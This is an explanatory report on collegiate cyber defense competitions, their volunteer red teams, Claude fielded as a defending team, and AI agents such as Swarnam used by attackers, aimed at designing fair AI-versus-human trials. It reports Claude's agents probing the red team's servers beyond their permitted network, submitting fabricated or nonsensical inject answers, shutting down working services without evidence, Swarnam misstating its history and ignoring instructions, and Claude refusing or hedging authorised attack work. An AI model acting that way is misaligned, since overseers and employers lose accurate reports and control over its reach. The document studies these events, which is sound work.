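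The NCCDC rules also ban scripts that deliberately break normal functions, such as one that cuts every outgoing connection after 30 seconds. Officials may penalise or disqualify anyone who causes the scoring engine to count a dead service as working, "with or without intent". They therefore don't have to prove that a student meant to cheat, but they still have to notice the fake and distinguish it from ordinary caution. For instance, removing unused programs from a server is standard practice in industry, but tirefire's list includes removing programs that administrators need.

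In a trial with ten networks, disqualifying a team would also remove a tenth of the results, and the loss wouldn't be random. The students most tempted to fake a service are likely to be those who can't restore the real one, possibly because the agent broke it.

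## The volunteer red team at the national collegiate finals

Every red team deduction from a collegiate team's score starts with a finding, an attacker's report of a successful break-in. Volunteers file these findings, though NCCDC's rules call them professionals. About 30 attacked in the 2026 final, seven of them from a hotel suite in Las Vegas. The Star names several of the seven, including security engineer Dan Borges, who has worked at Uber; security consultant David Cowen; and Alex Levinson, one of the team's leaders.

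Many of the red team's volunteers return year after year. Evan Anderson, who runs a security company in Denver, wrote in Security Intelligence in 2024 that he and Cowen had founded the national red team in the competition's second year. Both were still attacking in 2026. Borges attacked in his fifth national final in 2018 and was also there in 2026.

### How people join

Entry to the national team seems to depend on reputation and personal connections. Qweary, a locksmith in a first year of red teaming, had attacked in the Western regional and knew one of the veterans. Qweary was invited to the final on 19 April 2026, five days before play began. In *Red Teaming for Pacific Rim CCDC 2017* (2017), Dimmock advises anyone interested in joining a regional team to contact the regional director. The Mid-Atlantic director must approve each attacker, according to MACCDC's *2025 Mid Atlantic Qualifier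 Team Packet* (2025). The Department of Energy's student event, the CyberForce Competition, is stricter and requires attackers to pass a short CTF first (*Volunteer for Technical Roles During the Competition*, 2024).

Other attackers are former student competitors. In *Conquering Goliath as a CCDC Blue Teamer*, ap3x describes moving from a blue team to red teams in three regions. The national rules bar coaches from the red team, but former competitors may still know how a particular college tends to defend.

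The word "professional" therefore covers a wide range of people. Kopchak (2020) writes in *NECCDC 2020* that many Northeast attackers don't do offensive work full time and instead use what they know from running the same products at work. Kopchak was in charge of attacking the firewalls that year despite having almost no experience with their brand, and prepared by reading public documentation in 50 to 100 browser tabs. At the 2026 Western regional, eight of the attackers were students. An AI agent that outperformed "the red team" might have beaten Cowen or a student volunteer, so a trial would have to report each attacker's experience.

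### What they prepare

Levinson told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Star, that the red team is expected to attack with "custom malware, something unique and special they have never seen before". A practical reason is that students can install antivirus software, which recognises most well-known attack tools. Cobalt Strike's *National CCDC Red Team Fair and Balanced* (2013), an attacker's account published by the maker of a tool for simulated attacks, describes a custom program written to get past antivirus software.

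By 2018 the attackers were pooling their malware. In *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2018* (2018), Borges describes combining it into single installers, with at least seven backdoors for Windows and five for Linux. All the national attackers used these installers, so every blue team had much the same set of backdoors to find, and even an attacker with no talent for writing malware had a dozen good examples.

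Levinson's own tools mostly helped the attackers work together. One showed which backdoors were still connecting and which services were up at each team. Others kept changing the attacks' source addresses, because students had been watching the traffic and blocking anything unfamiliar. Borges calls this blocking "gaming the game" in *The Importance of CCDC Red Team Tooling* (2017). The new tools made the attack traffic look more like ordinary internet noise, so students had to examine the malware itself. An AI agent would need the same address-changing tools for a fair comparison with human attackers.

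The attackers also publish much of what they do. Cowen gives a debrief after each final covering techniques, tools and advice for defenders, and Borges thinks teams that ignore it put themselves at a disadvantage. In *Red Teaming the CCDC*, scriptjunkie advertises a talk on how attackers hid from students and which defenses hurt them most. ISEAGE's *Hall of Fame* lists Iowa State debriefs going back to 2013. This material is excellent for students, but, like the public team packets, it could also give an AI attacker a head start. That is fair only if the defenders have had time to study the same debriefs.

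### From the first minute to the last hour

At the finals, the attackers traditionally start at the same time as the students. According to a joke in an undated Cobalt Strike post, the network stays clean for "about five seconds". In 2013, the opening attack took one or two minutes and left the same backdoors on Windows machines at all ten teams. In 2018, the attackers got into a wide range of machines across the teams in less than five minutes.

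They hurry because, in the 2013 attacker's view, anyone who hasn't broken in by the time students have patched their machines and set up a firewall probably won't. The break-ins are often simple. ISEAGE's *Red Team Debrief* (2026), from an Iowa State event in February, lists default passwords as the most common way in and also includes a Windows flaw that became public in 2020. Qweary used the same flaw at the national final two months later and took over a team's user-account system within 15 minutes. Northeast attackers don't have to guess the first passwords, because NECCDL gives them the students' information packet.

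Once inside, the attackers set up several ways to get back in. By the end of the 2026 final, Qweary and its AI tools had recorded 44 of them on 13 machines. At the 2020 Northeast regional, part of Kopchak's job was to change firewall settings whenever students cut off another red team member. The red team kept some access to every team throughout that event.

The third stage is theft. The attackers in 2013 had strict instructions to stay quiet on the first day, so they recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and copied files. Organisers plant data for them to find, such as credit card numbers. In 2026, Qweary's haul included 165 invented employee records and a set of financial transactions worth $156 million on paper. Attackers can gain just as much by spying on students. *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2016* (2016) describes how Borges and Levinson got passwords and the text of injects at that year's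 final by watching what the students typed and saw.

On the second day the attackers become much more disruptive. In 2013 Cowen told his team to destroy the machines they controlled. Many students had saved copies of their machines on the first day, but the copies already contained the attackers' backdoors. When students restored a copy, the backdoor reconnected and the attackers destroyed the machine again. Going back to a clean machine removed the backdoors, but also the students' own repairs. In a trial, restoring a team's own saved copy therefore shouldn't count as proof that the attacker has been evicted, but switching to a fresh machine from the organisers should.

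In 2026 the red team set off malware it had placed on every team's network, and nearly every service on the scoreboard failed. Only the team that Qweary was attacking kept its services running, because it had found the malware first. By the last hours, though, Qweary had wiped that team's billing database, deleted 1,000 client records and permanently disabled its DNS.

An AI agent would need instructions for each of these stages. If it kept quietly copying files while the human attackers destroyed servers, the students would probably spend the second day dealing with the humans, and that distraction would be a large part of why the agent kept its access for so long.

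### Assigned targets and open targets

At the national final, organisers assign attackers to each blue team. Each team had two in 2013 and between two and four in 2026, with one of them leading. They rarely attack other teams, to avoid disrupting a colleague's access. At the Western regional, any attacker may target any team. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) describes a red team lead there who asked for more or less pressure on particular teams, and gives numbers for an invitational earlier in the year.

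| Event | Attackers | Blue teams | Attackers per team | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National final, 2013 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | Assigned |
| National final, 2026 | About 30 | 11 | About 2.7 | Assigned |
| Western regional, 2026 | About 30 over two days | 9 | At most about 3.3 | Open |
| Western invitational, 2026 | 8 to 12 | 45 | 0.18 to 0.27 | Open |

The counts for 2026 include the blue teams run by AI agents at the final and the regional. Red team attendance is hard to predict. Before the Western regional, Qweary expected about 10 attackers, which would have been 1.1 per team.

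At the invitational, each attacker covered roughly four to six teams. If the attackers divided their time evenly, a blue team received between 11 and 16 minutes of one person's attention per hour. At the 2026 final, a blue team received about 165 minutes of combined attacker time per hour, or 10 to 15 times as much. A blue team may have looked secure at the invitational only because the attackers had not yet gotten to it.

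The organisers could run a separate copy of an AI agent against each of the 45 teams for the entire event, while ten people could not give every team that much attention. The agent would probably get into more networks, but the result would mainly show that copies are easier to obtain than volunteers. That advantage may be important in the real world, but it would not show that the agent is better at attacking a network than a person with the same amount of time.

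Assigning attackers to particular blue teams solves the problem of attention, but some teams may get less skilled opponents. The 2013 attacker's girlfriend raised this objection when he described the arrangement to her. He answered that everyone began with the same backdoors on every network, and he called the result the fairest red team experience he had seen at a CCDC event. But the backdoors only equalized the start. After that, each pair decided for itself what to do, and a better pair would presumably do more damage.

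Pairs also vary in what they know. In 2016, Borges and Levinson faced eight students, so Borges took the Windows machines and Levinson the Linux ones. A pair with two Windows specialists might have left the Linux machines alone. If one blue team lost fewer points than another, nobody could tell whether it had defended better or faced weaker attackers.

In theory, open targets avoid this because the whole red team can use its skills against every network. In practice, attackers have to decide where to spend their time, and the lead can steer them. Borges writes that Levinson's charts in 2018 helped attackers see which blue teams "could use some extra attention". After an earlier Western regional, he wrote in *Red Teaming at WRCCDC 2016* (2016) that the attackers had contributed to "evening the playing field" on service uptime.

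Suppose one team stops half of attacks and another stops four in five. If each faces 10 attacks, the weaker team suffers five break-ins and the stronger team two. If the red team lead sees the stronger team coping easily and raises its total to 25 attacks, both teams suffer five. This is reasonable teaching because it gives good students a harder lesson, but the break-in counts no longer show that one team is much better than the other. An agent that did well against the stronger team wouldn't get the credit it deserved. Researchers could correct for the extra attacks only if someone had recorded every attack, failed or successful.

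In 2017, the Pacific Rim regional tried combining central and small groups of attackers. Dimmock belonged to both a "meta team" for Windows, which handled more than 100 connections to compromised machines at any time, and a smaller "red cell". A central group can keep access fairly equal while small groups concentrate on the details, but this arrangement makes it harder to separate one person's contribution from everyone else's. That would be a problem for a trial comparing an AI with professionals. If a colleague reopens the firewall for a human attacker, the agent should have similar help or both should work alone.

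### Does this resemble a real intruder?

In several respects the red team imitates a real attacker very well. Its members are skilled, their tools are new to the students, and they change their plans when students respond. In 2026, the blue team's repairs forced Qweary to recreate a stolen form of high-level access three times on the first day. Qweary then saved it for the second day, when it still worked. An attack that followed a fixed script would have kept using it until the students found the cause.

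In 2016 Borges used ordinary administration software, which didn't look malicious, to take control of machines. The students found and investigated it but let it run for much of the competition because they couldn't tell whether it belonged there. Real intruders also hide behind legitimate software, but the trick works particularly well against people who took over the network that morning. A company's own administrator would be more likely to know that nobody on staff had installed the program.

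The break-in is the least realistic part of the simulated attack. Kennesaw State University's *'Adversarial engineering' is strengthening security practitioners* (2017) quotes Andy Green, a lecturer in information security, as saying that student teams "always will" get compromised. The organisers sometimes make sure of this, as in 2013, when they planted a hidden way into an internal system that one attacker discovered and the others then used. A competition in which attackers always get in can't be used to estimate how likely they are to get in at all, which is mostly what a company wants to know.

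The attackers also have less reason to hide than a criminal or a spy would. Dimmock's group copied the login secrets of many accounts at once. He says that taking them one at a time is better practice in a real engagement, but he justifies the bulk copying by calling CCDC "the wild west". His group also saw no need for relay servers to conceal its main ones, because it expected students to block an intruder and move on without investigating. Attackers usually face little penalty for being noticed. An exception occurred at the 2011 Mid-Atlantic regional, where the attacker Georgia Weidman spent a few hours in a mock jail because of footage from a blue team's cameras, according to Tenable's *Mid-Atlantic CCDC Lessons Learned in Communication* (2011).

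Kopchak admits that real networks rarely have so many implants on each machine. Having so many makes it easier to find one and harder to remove them all. It also makes the volunteers a misleading standard for stealth. If students took twice as long to notice an AI agent as to notice the red team, the agent might still be clumsy by a spy's standards, because the volunteers were hardly trying to hide. A trial could ask both the agent and the volunteers to stay hidden, much as the 2013 team ordered its members to stay quiet on the first day, and take points off either for being noticed.

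The fixed closing time also gives the red team little reason not to destroy everything in the last hour, since its access becomes worthless when the event ends. A real spy would usually prefer to remain unnoticed for months. A real extortionist might do sudden damage, but would want money to undo it. At the 2026 Western regional, one blue team recovered its ransomed machines in exchange for five squats per attacker rather than money.

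Pranks are also a tradition. At the 2026 final, one group of attackers made its blue team's mouse cursor about 20 times larger. The students kept working, so the attackers added hundreds more cursors and crashed the machine. Such pranks are good for morale, but they also reveal the break-in. A student who reports a giant cursor hasn't shown that they can detect an intruder who is trying to stay hidden, so researchers would have to exclude these cases when measuring detection times.

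Most of these departures from reality exist because the red team is there to teach. Green says the event isn't about "burning boxes", attackers' slang for destroying machines, although that is roughly how the 2013 final ended. Borges rejects the complaint that the red team always wins, and compares the team to a natural disaster, which doesn't compete with anyone. Kopchak thinks the red team is responsible for giving every team a fair and equal experience, and values the debriefs afterwards. Attackers in a trial should also divide their attention equally among the defenders, although criminals don't do this with their victims.

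The volunteers are therefore a better model of what a skilled and rather noisy intruder does after getting in than of how one gets in. They could still be a useful comparison for an AI attacker if both had the same access and the same instructions about stealth. Otherwise, a difference between them might reflect only the red team's customs.

### Findings that nobody counts

Even a well-matched comparison could fail if officials stop counting findings. Before the 2026 season's AI tools, Qweary usually submitted 5 to 10 findings per event. At the Western regional, Qweary submitted more than 30 on the first day using AI agents. The gold team lead then asked for no more reports after that day, except of novel, inventive or unusually harmful attacks.

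The officials may have had more reports than they could use, and they had probably seen enough to rank the students. But the cut-off hides whether an attacker can keep going, which is one of the main things a trial should measure. Suppose two attackers each make 30 routine break-ins on the first day. On the second day, one makes 30 more and the other loses all access. Under this limit, both finish with 30 findings. The cut-off is also most likely to affect the strongest attackers, because they produce the most findings.

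The rules can discourage attackers from producing the evidence. The 2013 final, like the 2012 Mid-Atlantic regional, counted full control of a machine only once for each method, so the attackers saw no point in using the same method on it again. A person who understands the scoring will move on, but an AI agent without the same instructions might keep breaking in the same way, which would disrupt the students further without earning more credit.

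In 2018 the national organisers introduced a partial remedy. They required attackers to place a flag on each machine they had taken over, and software on the machine then checked that the access had lasted. A program can do this every few minutes for the whole event without anyone having to read a report, so it would record late break-ins as readily as early ones. It would still miss an attacker who copied a database and left, and students might find the flag before they found the intruder.

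## Claude as a defending team in collegiate competitions, 2025 and 2026

At some collegiate events, the volunteer red team has also attacked a network that AI agents were defending. Anthropic ran these blue teams on its model Claude, and four of their results are public.

| Event | Length | Claude's place | Student teams it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 8 hours | 10th of 28 | 18 of 27 |
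| Western regional, March 2025 | 16 hours over two days | 6th of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| Western regional, March 2026 | Two days | 5th of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| National final, April 2026 | 16 hours over two days | 7th of 11 | 4 of 10 |

Anthropic itself published Claude's 2025 placings. The 2026 placings come from Qweary, who attacked at both events, and The Star also reports Claude's placing in the final.

The placements don't form a trend because the opposing teams differed so much between events. The student teams at the final had advanced through regionals, while the qualifier also included teams that went no further. Beating four of the student finalists may be a better result than beating 18 teams at the qualifier.

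Anthropic also had two AI teams in the 2026 Western qualifier, according to Qweary. Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense*, a student club's record of its own results, dates that event to 7 February. Claude's placings there don't seem to be public, so the table may omit its best or worst result of the year.

### Unofficial places

NCCDC's rules require competitors to be full-time students and leave exhibition teams unranked. No published account says officials classed Claude's team as an exhibition team, but the rules have no other category that would fit it.

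The colleges' reports omit Claude. Dakota State University says ten teams competed in the final, and Western Washington University's *WWU Cyber Defense Team claims third place at national cybersecurity competition* (2026) names all ten without mentioning Anthropic's team. UT San Antonio reports finishing sixth, which puts Claude seventh on the scoreboard of eleven teams. The next student team was eighth on that scoreboard and presumably seventh in the official ranking.

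The points behind Claude's unofficial place don't appear to be public, so it's unclear whether Claude missed sixth place by ten points or two thousand. Anthropic's list of its security research posts includes an article on the 2025 competitions but none on the 2026 ones. The April final seems to be the latest competition Claude has entered.

### How the agents ran a network

A language model can only act on a computer through tools. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude a tool that typed commands into a terminal, the text window administrators use to control a machine, and returned the output. At the qualifier, the researchers accidentally installed an outdated version, which made Claude's work harder. At the regional, they used a better version that showed Claude something closer to what a person would see. It was still limited to text, although the networks typically include as many Windows machines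 as Linux ones, and students can manage Windows by clicking through menus.

Anthropic also gave copies of Claude different roles. Some worked on hardening (closing known weaknesses before anybody uses them), and others responded to incidents. Student teams divide the work in a similar way.

Memory was a harder problem, because two days of commands and output won't fit in a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When the window was nearly full, Claude had to write a summary of its progress to a file, and a new copy continued from it. The new copy started without any information the summary left out. Anthropic says the method generally worked well.

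The staff gave minimal help, mostly to install software Claude needed, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*. Axios names Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. Anthropic released it about two weeks after the qualifier, so the two 2025 results may come from different models as well as different tools.

Much less is known about the 2026 set-up. Qweary counted 30 to 40 agents at the regional, where two Anthropic research fellows ran the team. At the final, up to 32 agents worked with little help from employees. Neither account explains how the agents kept track of one another's changes, which matters because one agent can easily undo another's repair.

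### Losing track of the task

One server at the 2025 regional played an animation of an aquarium whenever somebody logged in. Keane Lucas, the Anthropic researcher who entered Claude in the competitions, told Axios that a person can stop the animation by pressing Control-C. Claude didn't think to do this, and the fish, drawn in text characters, immediately filled its context window. Claude then summarised what it had seen, but the next copy forgot that it had been trying to log in, and Claude never got into that server.

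Claude also stopped working at one of the qualifying events, where it eventually produced what Anthropic calls quasi-philosophical rumination. The announcement for Lucas's (2025) conference talk, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*, describes the model as "devolving into security philosophy when overwhelmed". Anthropic doesn't fully understand why this happened. It compares the episode to Claude's odd behaviour when it ran a small shop for about a month, so the length of the task may be part of the cause.

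Despite this, Anthropic says Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services. If so, Claude presumably finished sixth of nine because it lost points on injects or penalties, but Anthropic gives no score breakdown to confirm this.

### Many answers, over half of them bad

Qweary's account of the 2026 regional describes nearly the opposite pattern. Claude was worse than most of the student teams at keeping services up, and it lost more points to the red team than most of them did. The network may have been harder to defend, since it had almost twice as many scored services as that season's earlier invitationals. The students also had help from Claude this time. The two accounts may also differ because Anthropic was judging its own product and Qweary was attacking it.

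Qweary believes that Claude submitted more inject responses than all the student teams combined. This is hard to believe, because if every team received the same injects and Claude answered each one once, the eight student teams would have answered fewer than one in eight of them on average. Claude may have answered some injects several times, or Qweary may have overestimated the difference.

The orange team judged over half of Claude's responses to be nonsensical, incomplete or made up. Students also do badly on injects, and the average mark at the Northeast regional was 38%. But a student's half-finished report is usually less dangerous to an employer than a complete one about events that never happened, because the employer can see that something is missing.

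Claude still finished fifth. Its usable answers probably made up for some of the points it lost on services, so its rank should not be treated as a measure of security.

### A taunt and a reply

On the second day of the regional, the orange team asked every blue team to print a message on its thermal printer. Claude didn't have one, so it used an ordinary printer and addressed the message to the red team. Claude boasted that it never slept or got frustrated, and claimed to have found several backdoors and the red team's control server, the machine attackers use to direct the computers they have taken over.

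One of those backdoors was an account called svc_backup, which Qweary had planted as a decoy. Qweary hoped Claude would delete it and assume the system was secure, while Qweary's better-hidden access survived. Qweary thinks this worked. A trial that counted the backdoors Claude found would have given it credit for the decoy.

The red team wrote back that Claude had identified the wrong control server and suggested that it look more closely at some of the services and files it assumed were its own. Just after that, another attacker took down Claude's router. When the router came back, the agents slowly began restoring services, but then started shutting them off, apparently because they believed attackers had tampered with them. The agents eventually corrected themselves, but lost a lot of time.

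Qweary blames the message for the shutdowns, which is plausible because the agents turned off the kind of thing it had told them to distrust. But the router had failed at almost the same time, and the agents may have mistaken the outage's effects for signs of an intrusion. The agents' logs might show which explanation is right if Anthropic published them. The red team's hint was also partly true, since Qweary did have other hidden access, so it was reasonable for the agents to be suspicious. But they should have had evidence before turning off working services.

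The agents then began scanning and probing the red team's real control servers, which is grounds for disqualification under the national rules. According to Qweary, the officials instead talked to Claude's team about the rules. That was sensible for an experiment, but student teams couldn't count on the same leniency.

At the national final, Claude's team seems to have made a more ordinary mistake. The Star reports that one of the attackers' agents broke into a machine using the default password of newly installed software. It doesn't name the blue team, but that attacker was assigned to Claude's.

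### Unequal conditions

Claude and the students rarely faced the same attacks. At the 2025 qualifier, Claude was attacked less heavily than the students, which probably helped it finish tenth, but Anthropic doesn't say how large the difference was. At the 2026 regional, attackers could choose their targets, and nobody seems to have published how many attacks each team received.

At the final, Claude defended against the red team's founders, Cowen and Anderson, who directed their own AI agents. Claude may therefore have faced fewer human attackers than some of the student teams did, but the two it faced were among the most experienced.

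The students also had to defend things that Claude didn't. In 2025 these included vulnerable security cameras. In 2026 Claude's team had no camera, thermal printer or control panel for a simulated hydroelectric plant, because these devices needed physical connections that its set-up didn't support. Attackers kept setting off the control panel's lights and sirens. One person nearly flipped a table, and some teams unplugged the panel and accepted the loss of points. Claude didn't have to deal with these attacks. It isn't clear how officials scored the missing devices, but if they gave Claude no points for them, that may have lowered its score.

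The number of agents is harder to interpret because agent-hours and person-hours aren't equivalent. Over 16 hours, 32 agents could put in up to 512 agent-hours, compared with 128 person-hours for eight students. An agent can read a log in seconds but lose that information when its context is next summarized, while a student who saw something strange in the morning will probably remember it in the afternoon. Comparing what each team cost to run would be fairer, but those figures aren't public either. Qweary describes Claude's team at the 2026 regional as having unlimited tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Each student team had $100 worth of tokens.

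Anthropic paid for those student tokens, so Claude was competing against people who had AI help. But one attacker broke into every student team's router, found the keys to the team's Claude account and read all of the team's conversations with the model. If a student had pasted in the network's layout and asked how to secure it, the red team would have seen that layout.

The company also paid for some of the red team's use of Claude and logged the sponsored use on both sides. It therefore competed, supplied its rivals and the attackers, and held much of the data. Nothing suggests that it influenced the scoring. But a trial shouldn't depend on one company for all these roles, particularly one that can decide afterwards whether to publish. The organisers should keep their own logs and announce before the event that they will release the results.

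### What a defending AI can show about an attacking one

An attacking agent would share some of Claude's weaknesses. It would also have to remember, for two days, which machines it had entered and which backdoors still worked. If it started discussing philosophy instead of attacking on the first afternoon, the students might appear to have beaten it when they had done nothing. Researchers would need to read the agent's logs to tell whether the students had stopped it or it had lost track of its task.

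An attacking agent also reads text that its opponents control. Students who had heard about the aquarium could put one on every server, which might stop a badly equipped agent but delay a human attacker by about a second. Researchers should test the agent on such screens beforehand and fix its tools, or the trial will measure how well it handles them instead of how well it attacks. The trial should still allow misleading messages and record whether they work, because a company could also leave false notes for an intruder.

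Claude's final rankings are a much less useful guide to how well it would attack. A defender has to protect every machine, so the server that Claude couldn't log in to was a gap in its defense. An attacker who couldn't get into one server could move on to another. Anthropic similarly says that attackers need to succeed only once and defenders every time. A model that finishes seventh as a defender could therefore be a very dangerous attacker. A strong defender could also be a weak attacker, since it may earn its points from password changes and policy documents without ever having to find a flaw or stay hidden.

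All four results also predate the models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range, so they are weak evidence about how newer models would perform in either role.

Claude's probing of the red team is probably the most relevant incident for a trial. The agents went outside their permitted network even though their job was to defend it. An attacking agent's job is to look for other machines to break into, so it would have many more opportunities to do the same. At the regional, the probes reached only the red team's servers, so a talk with the officials was enough. It would not have been enough if the agents had entered an outsider's server.

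## Red teamers using AI agents against student defenders, 2026

In the 2026 season, while Claude was defending a network, red team volunteers used AI agents to attack the students. This is the closest precedent found for testing AI attackers against human defenders. But people directed the agents, choosing targets and stepping in when something went wrong, so the results reflect the performance of AI-assisted red teamers rather than an AI agent attacking alone.

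A smaller exercise may come closer to testing an AI attacker against a live defender. BSidesAugusta's *What's an agentic CtF?* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, describes an AI agent that had 30 minutes to capture five flags while a defender tried to stop it. It's unclear whether the defender reacted during those 30 minutes or only prepared obstacles beforehand, which would have made the task harder without giving the agent a live opponent.

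### How people and agents divided the work

At the national final, Dan Borges saved time by giving his agents the repetitive work. According to The Star, he had them try to install malicious software on several dozen machines while he planned the next stage of the attack himself. "I can go fast, and I can go wide," he said.

David Cowen and Evan Anderson gave their agents more freedom. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer, to organise attacks as well as carry them out, and they sometimes left the room while it worked. They still limited their agents to particular tasks and tried to catch serious mistakes. The break-in with a default password happened while Cowen was out buying food, and the agent then gave the password to the other agents. This may be the season's best public example of an agent finding and using an opening with nobody watching.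 But the defenders were Claude's team, so we can't tell from it whether students would have changed the password in time.

Swarnam is an open-source system built on Claude Code. *Building Swarnam* (Qweary, 2026) describes its eight agents: a coordinator and specialists in jobs such as exploring the network, breaking in and keeping access. The human attacker names a target and a goal, then either reviews each step or lets the agents act by themselves. In one attack, the agents used a break-in on a second machine to get further into the one they had been told to attack.

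The agents coordinate through shared files instead of sending one another messages. They read and update lists of the targets, the stolen passwords, the access they have set up and the methods the students have already caught. Qweary chose files because long exchanges between agents would have cost too much, and because specialist agents might otherwise stray into one another's jobs. The files also help people cooperate, since one attacker can look up a password that another stole.

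The eight agents did not work eight times as fast as one because the specialists couldn't operate the attack tools directly. The coordinator had to run their commands for them, so jobs meant to run at the same time ran one after another. At the final, Qweary ran two copies of the whole system and had the first write instructions for the second so that they wouldn't interfere with each other.

Qweary had Swarnam study recorded traffic from earlier Western competitions to learn the usual network layouts and default passwords, then tested it at the Pacific Rim regional a week before the Western one. Human veterans would already know much of this but new volunteers wouldn't, so any help Swarnam gave them may have come partly from the recordings rather than the model's skill.

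### Noise on the students' networks

Magill, whose UCF team defended at the final, thought the agents had made the red team less careful. He writes that Claude was testing all of his team's web applications at once and that the students were swamped. At the 2024 final, the attackers assigned to UCF were quiet even while testing. Kalen McNab of Dakota State University, however, said the competition reflected real attackers who are "trying to stay under the radar". Each team faced different attackers, so Magill's and McNab's descriptions may both be accurate.

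Qweary's account of the final supports Magill's point about the noise. Qweary's opponents were recording every packet that crossed their network, and some of the logs, which another red teamer posted, show Swarnam sending one badly formatted, slightly different request after another. A capable security team could probably spot that traffic quickly, but eight students with a report due might never get through the alerts. A trial would therefore need to record whether the noise exposed the attacker or hid it.

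Attackers also used AI at the Northeast regional. NECCDL's closing slides name Claude "Red Team MVP" and put AI spending at more than $3,000, or at least $300 for each of the ten attackers. The attackers had 70 years of combined experience at that event, so Claude was helping people who already knew the job well. The slides don't measure what the attackers gained from the spending.

The conditions varied a good deal between the four events where attackers are known to have used AI.

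| Event in 2026 | Attackers' AI | Students' AI | Public result for AI-assisted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Rim regional | Swarnam's first live test | Unknown | None |
| Northeast regional | Over $3,000 of Claude use | Unknown | None |
| Western regional | Swarnam and other uses of Claude | $100 of Claude tokens per team | One attacker's findings |
| National final | No restrictions, according to Magill | Chatbots only | One attacking team's points |

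### Two results that can't be credited to AI alone

Qweary's findings rose at least threefold, from 5–10 per event to more than 30 on the first day of the Western regional, even though Qweary spent much of that day helping students set up their computers. But this was Qweary's first year of red teaming, so some improvement was likely by March anyway. The network was also much larger than at the earlier invitationals, which gave every attacker more to break into.

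The count may also have risen because Swarnam logged what it did on each machine, which gave Qweary better records. Qweary says the greatest personal benefit was organisational, because keeping track of so many machines had been impossible before. Some of the extra findings may therefore be break-ins that Qweary would previously have made but not written up, rather than additional break-ins.

The more than 2,500 points in accepted reports at the national final are even harder to interpret, because four people earned them together. Egyp7, a veteran, led the attackers, and they shared passwords and access throughout. Qweary doesn't say how many of the points came from Swarnam. Several of the other attackers also used AI, and most probably had easier opponents, so an average result for the red team would be less disappointing than if the others had worked without AI.

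The student team placed sixth, so it was presumably UT San Antonio's. Its captain said afterwards that the team had "strong layers in some places and thin coverage in others". This fits Qweary's account that the firewalls frustrated several experienced attackers but the students never found the access Qweary had set up on eight Linux machines. A points total can't show whether Swarnam was good at finding the thinly covered places or whether any competent attacker would have found them.

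One of the team's most useful discoveries is hard to credit to either Qweary or Swarnam alone. Qweary noticed that Swarnam wasn't erasing its command history, despite repeated instructions, and interrupted it. Before deleting the history, Qweary read it and found the password to an administrator account that a student had secretly created. The attackers used that account for the rest of the competition. Swarnam's mistake led Qweary to read the history, but an agent working alone would probably have left its traces in place and missed the password.

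### Four students with Swarnam and four without

The Western regional came closer to a controlled comparison. Eight cybersecurity students volunteered as attackers, and four of them used Swarnam. Qweary calls this "an organic comparison group" and says the difference in output between those who used it and those who didn't was "immense". Everyone who used or watched Swarnam apparently agreed.

Qweary built Swarnam, however, and gives no figures for either group of students. The officials presumably have each student's findings, and Anthropic's logs should contain at least some of the conversations with Claude. Qweary also doesn't say how the students ended up in their groups, how skilled they were beforehand or which teams they attacked. Nobody seems to have decided in advance what would count as doing better.

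Good hackers may be more likely to choose AI, so it matters how the groups formed. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at another 2026 contest used AI agents, while the teams that might have needed help mostly didn't. If the four most enthusiastic students at the regional chose Swarnam, they might have beaten the other four without it.

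The groups also didn't stay separate. Qweary coached the students using Swarnam but also gave information to every attacker who needed it, so the students without Swarnam may have benefited from what it found. Some students with Swarnam couldn't redirect it when it did something unexpected, and fell back on less effective attacks or their own Claude accounts. At the Pacific Rim regional, two attackers who saw Swarnam working had bought subscriptions on the spot to use it. People in a comparison group may do the same unless the organisers forbid it.

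To make this an experiment, the organisers would have had to randomly choose which students used the AI system, train both groups for the same length of time, and give each student a separate copy of the same network with comparable defenders. They would also have had to choose an outcome beforehand, such as how many hours of access each student kept, and have it scored by someone who didn't know which students had used AI.

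Even then, eight students would be very few. There are 70 ways to choose which four get the system, so if it made no difference, there would be a 1 in 70 chance, or about 1.4%, that all four users did better than all four non-users. If the non-user did better in two of the 16 possible pairings of a user with a non-user, the probability of a result at least that favourable to the system arising by chance would be 4 in 70, or nearly 6%, which most researchers wouldn't find convincing. The experiment could therefore detect only a very large effect, though Qweary's description suggests there may have been one.

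Even a better comparison would measure people using AI, whose results can differ greatly from those of an agent alone. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, describe a test by RAND, a research organisation, of how much AI helped people with hacking challenges. The improvement was statistically insignificant, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, running newer models, later solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance. The newer models may explain much of the change, and the challenges had no human defenders. But a trial that gave an agent only to inexperienced attackers could seriously underestimate the agent's abilities.

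### The missing data from the logging proxy

Anthropic logged the sponsored use of Claude at the Western regional through a proxy, a server that relays messages and keeps a copy. The black team's leader built the red team's proxy. The logs could show which attacks the agents suggested, which of those people changed, and how the students used Claude to respond.

Searches found no published results from the proxy, and its logs are probably incomplete. The proxy didn't work smoothly with Swarnam on the first day, so the organisers gave attackers keys that connected directly to Claude while they fixed it. Qweary ran a second copy of Swarnam on a personal account throughout, and some students switched to personal accounts. A comparison based on the proxy logs alone would miss some of the AI use, including work by the season's best-documented attacker.

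With the direct keys used as a workaround, Swarnam didn't automatically load its instruction files, and Qweary noticed weaker results. The students therefore faced a less capable attacker for part of the event, for reasons unrelated to their defense. In a trial, officials should test the proxy with the actual agent beforehand and stop the clock if the proxy fails.

Swarnam's account of events wasn't fully reliable either. At the end of the national final, it congratulated Qweary on taking it to nationals "on its first deployment", although Qweary had already used it at two regionals. Swarnam also wrote a 703-line report on the attack for the students and organisers, which may be excellent teaching material but could contain similar errors.

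### What the model could do and what it would do

Claude sometimes refuses to help with attacks, even when the organisers have authorised them. During Swarnam's development, Qweary sorted these refusals into three kinds: flat refusals, hesitant answers that eventually completed the task, and finished work with so many disclaimers that it was harder to use. All three slowed the work, but only a flat refusal would be obvious from a list of successful attacks.

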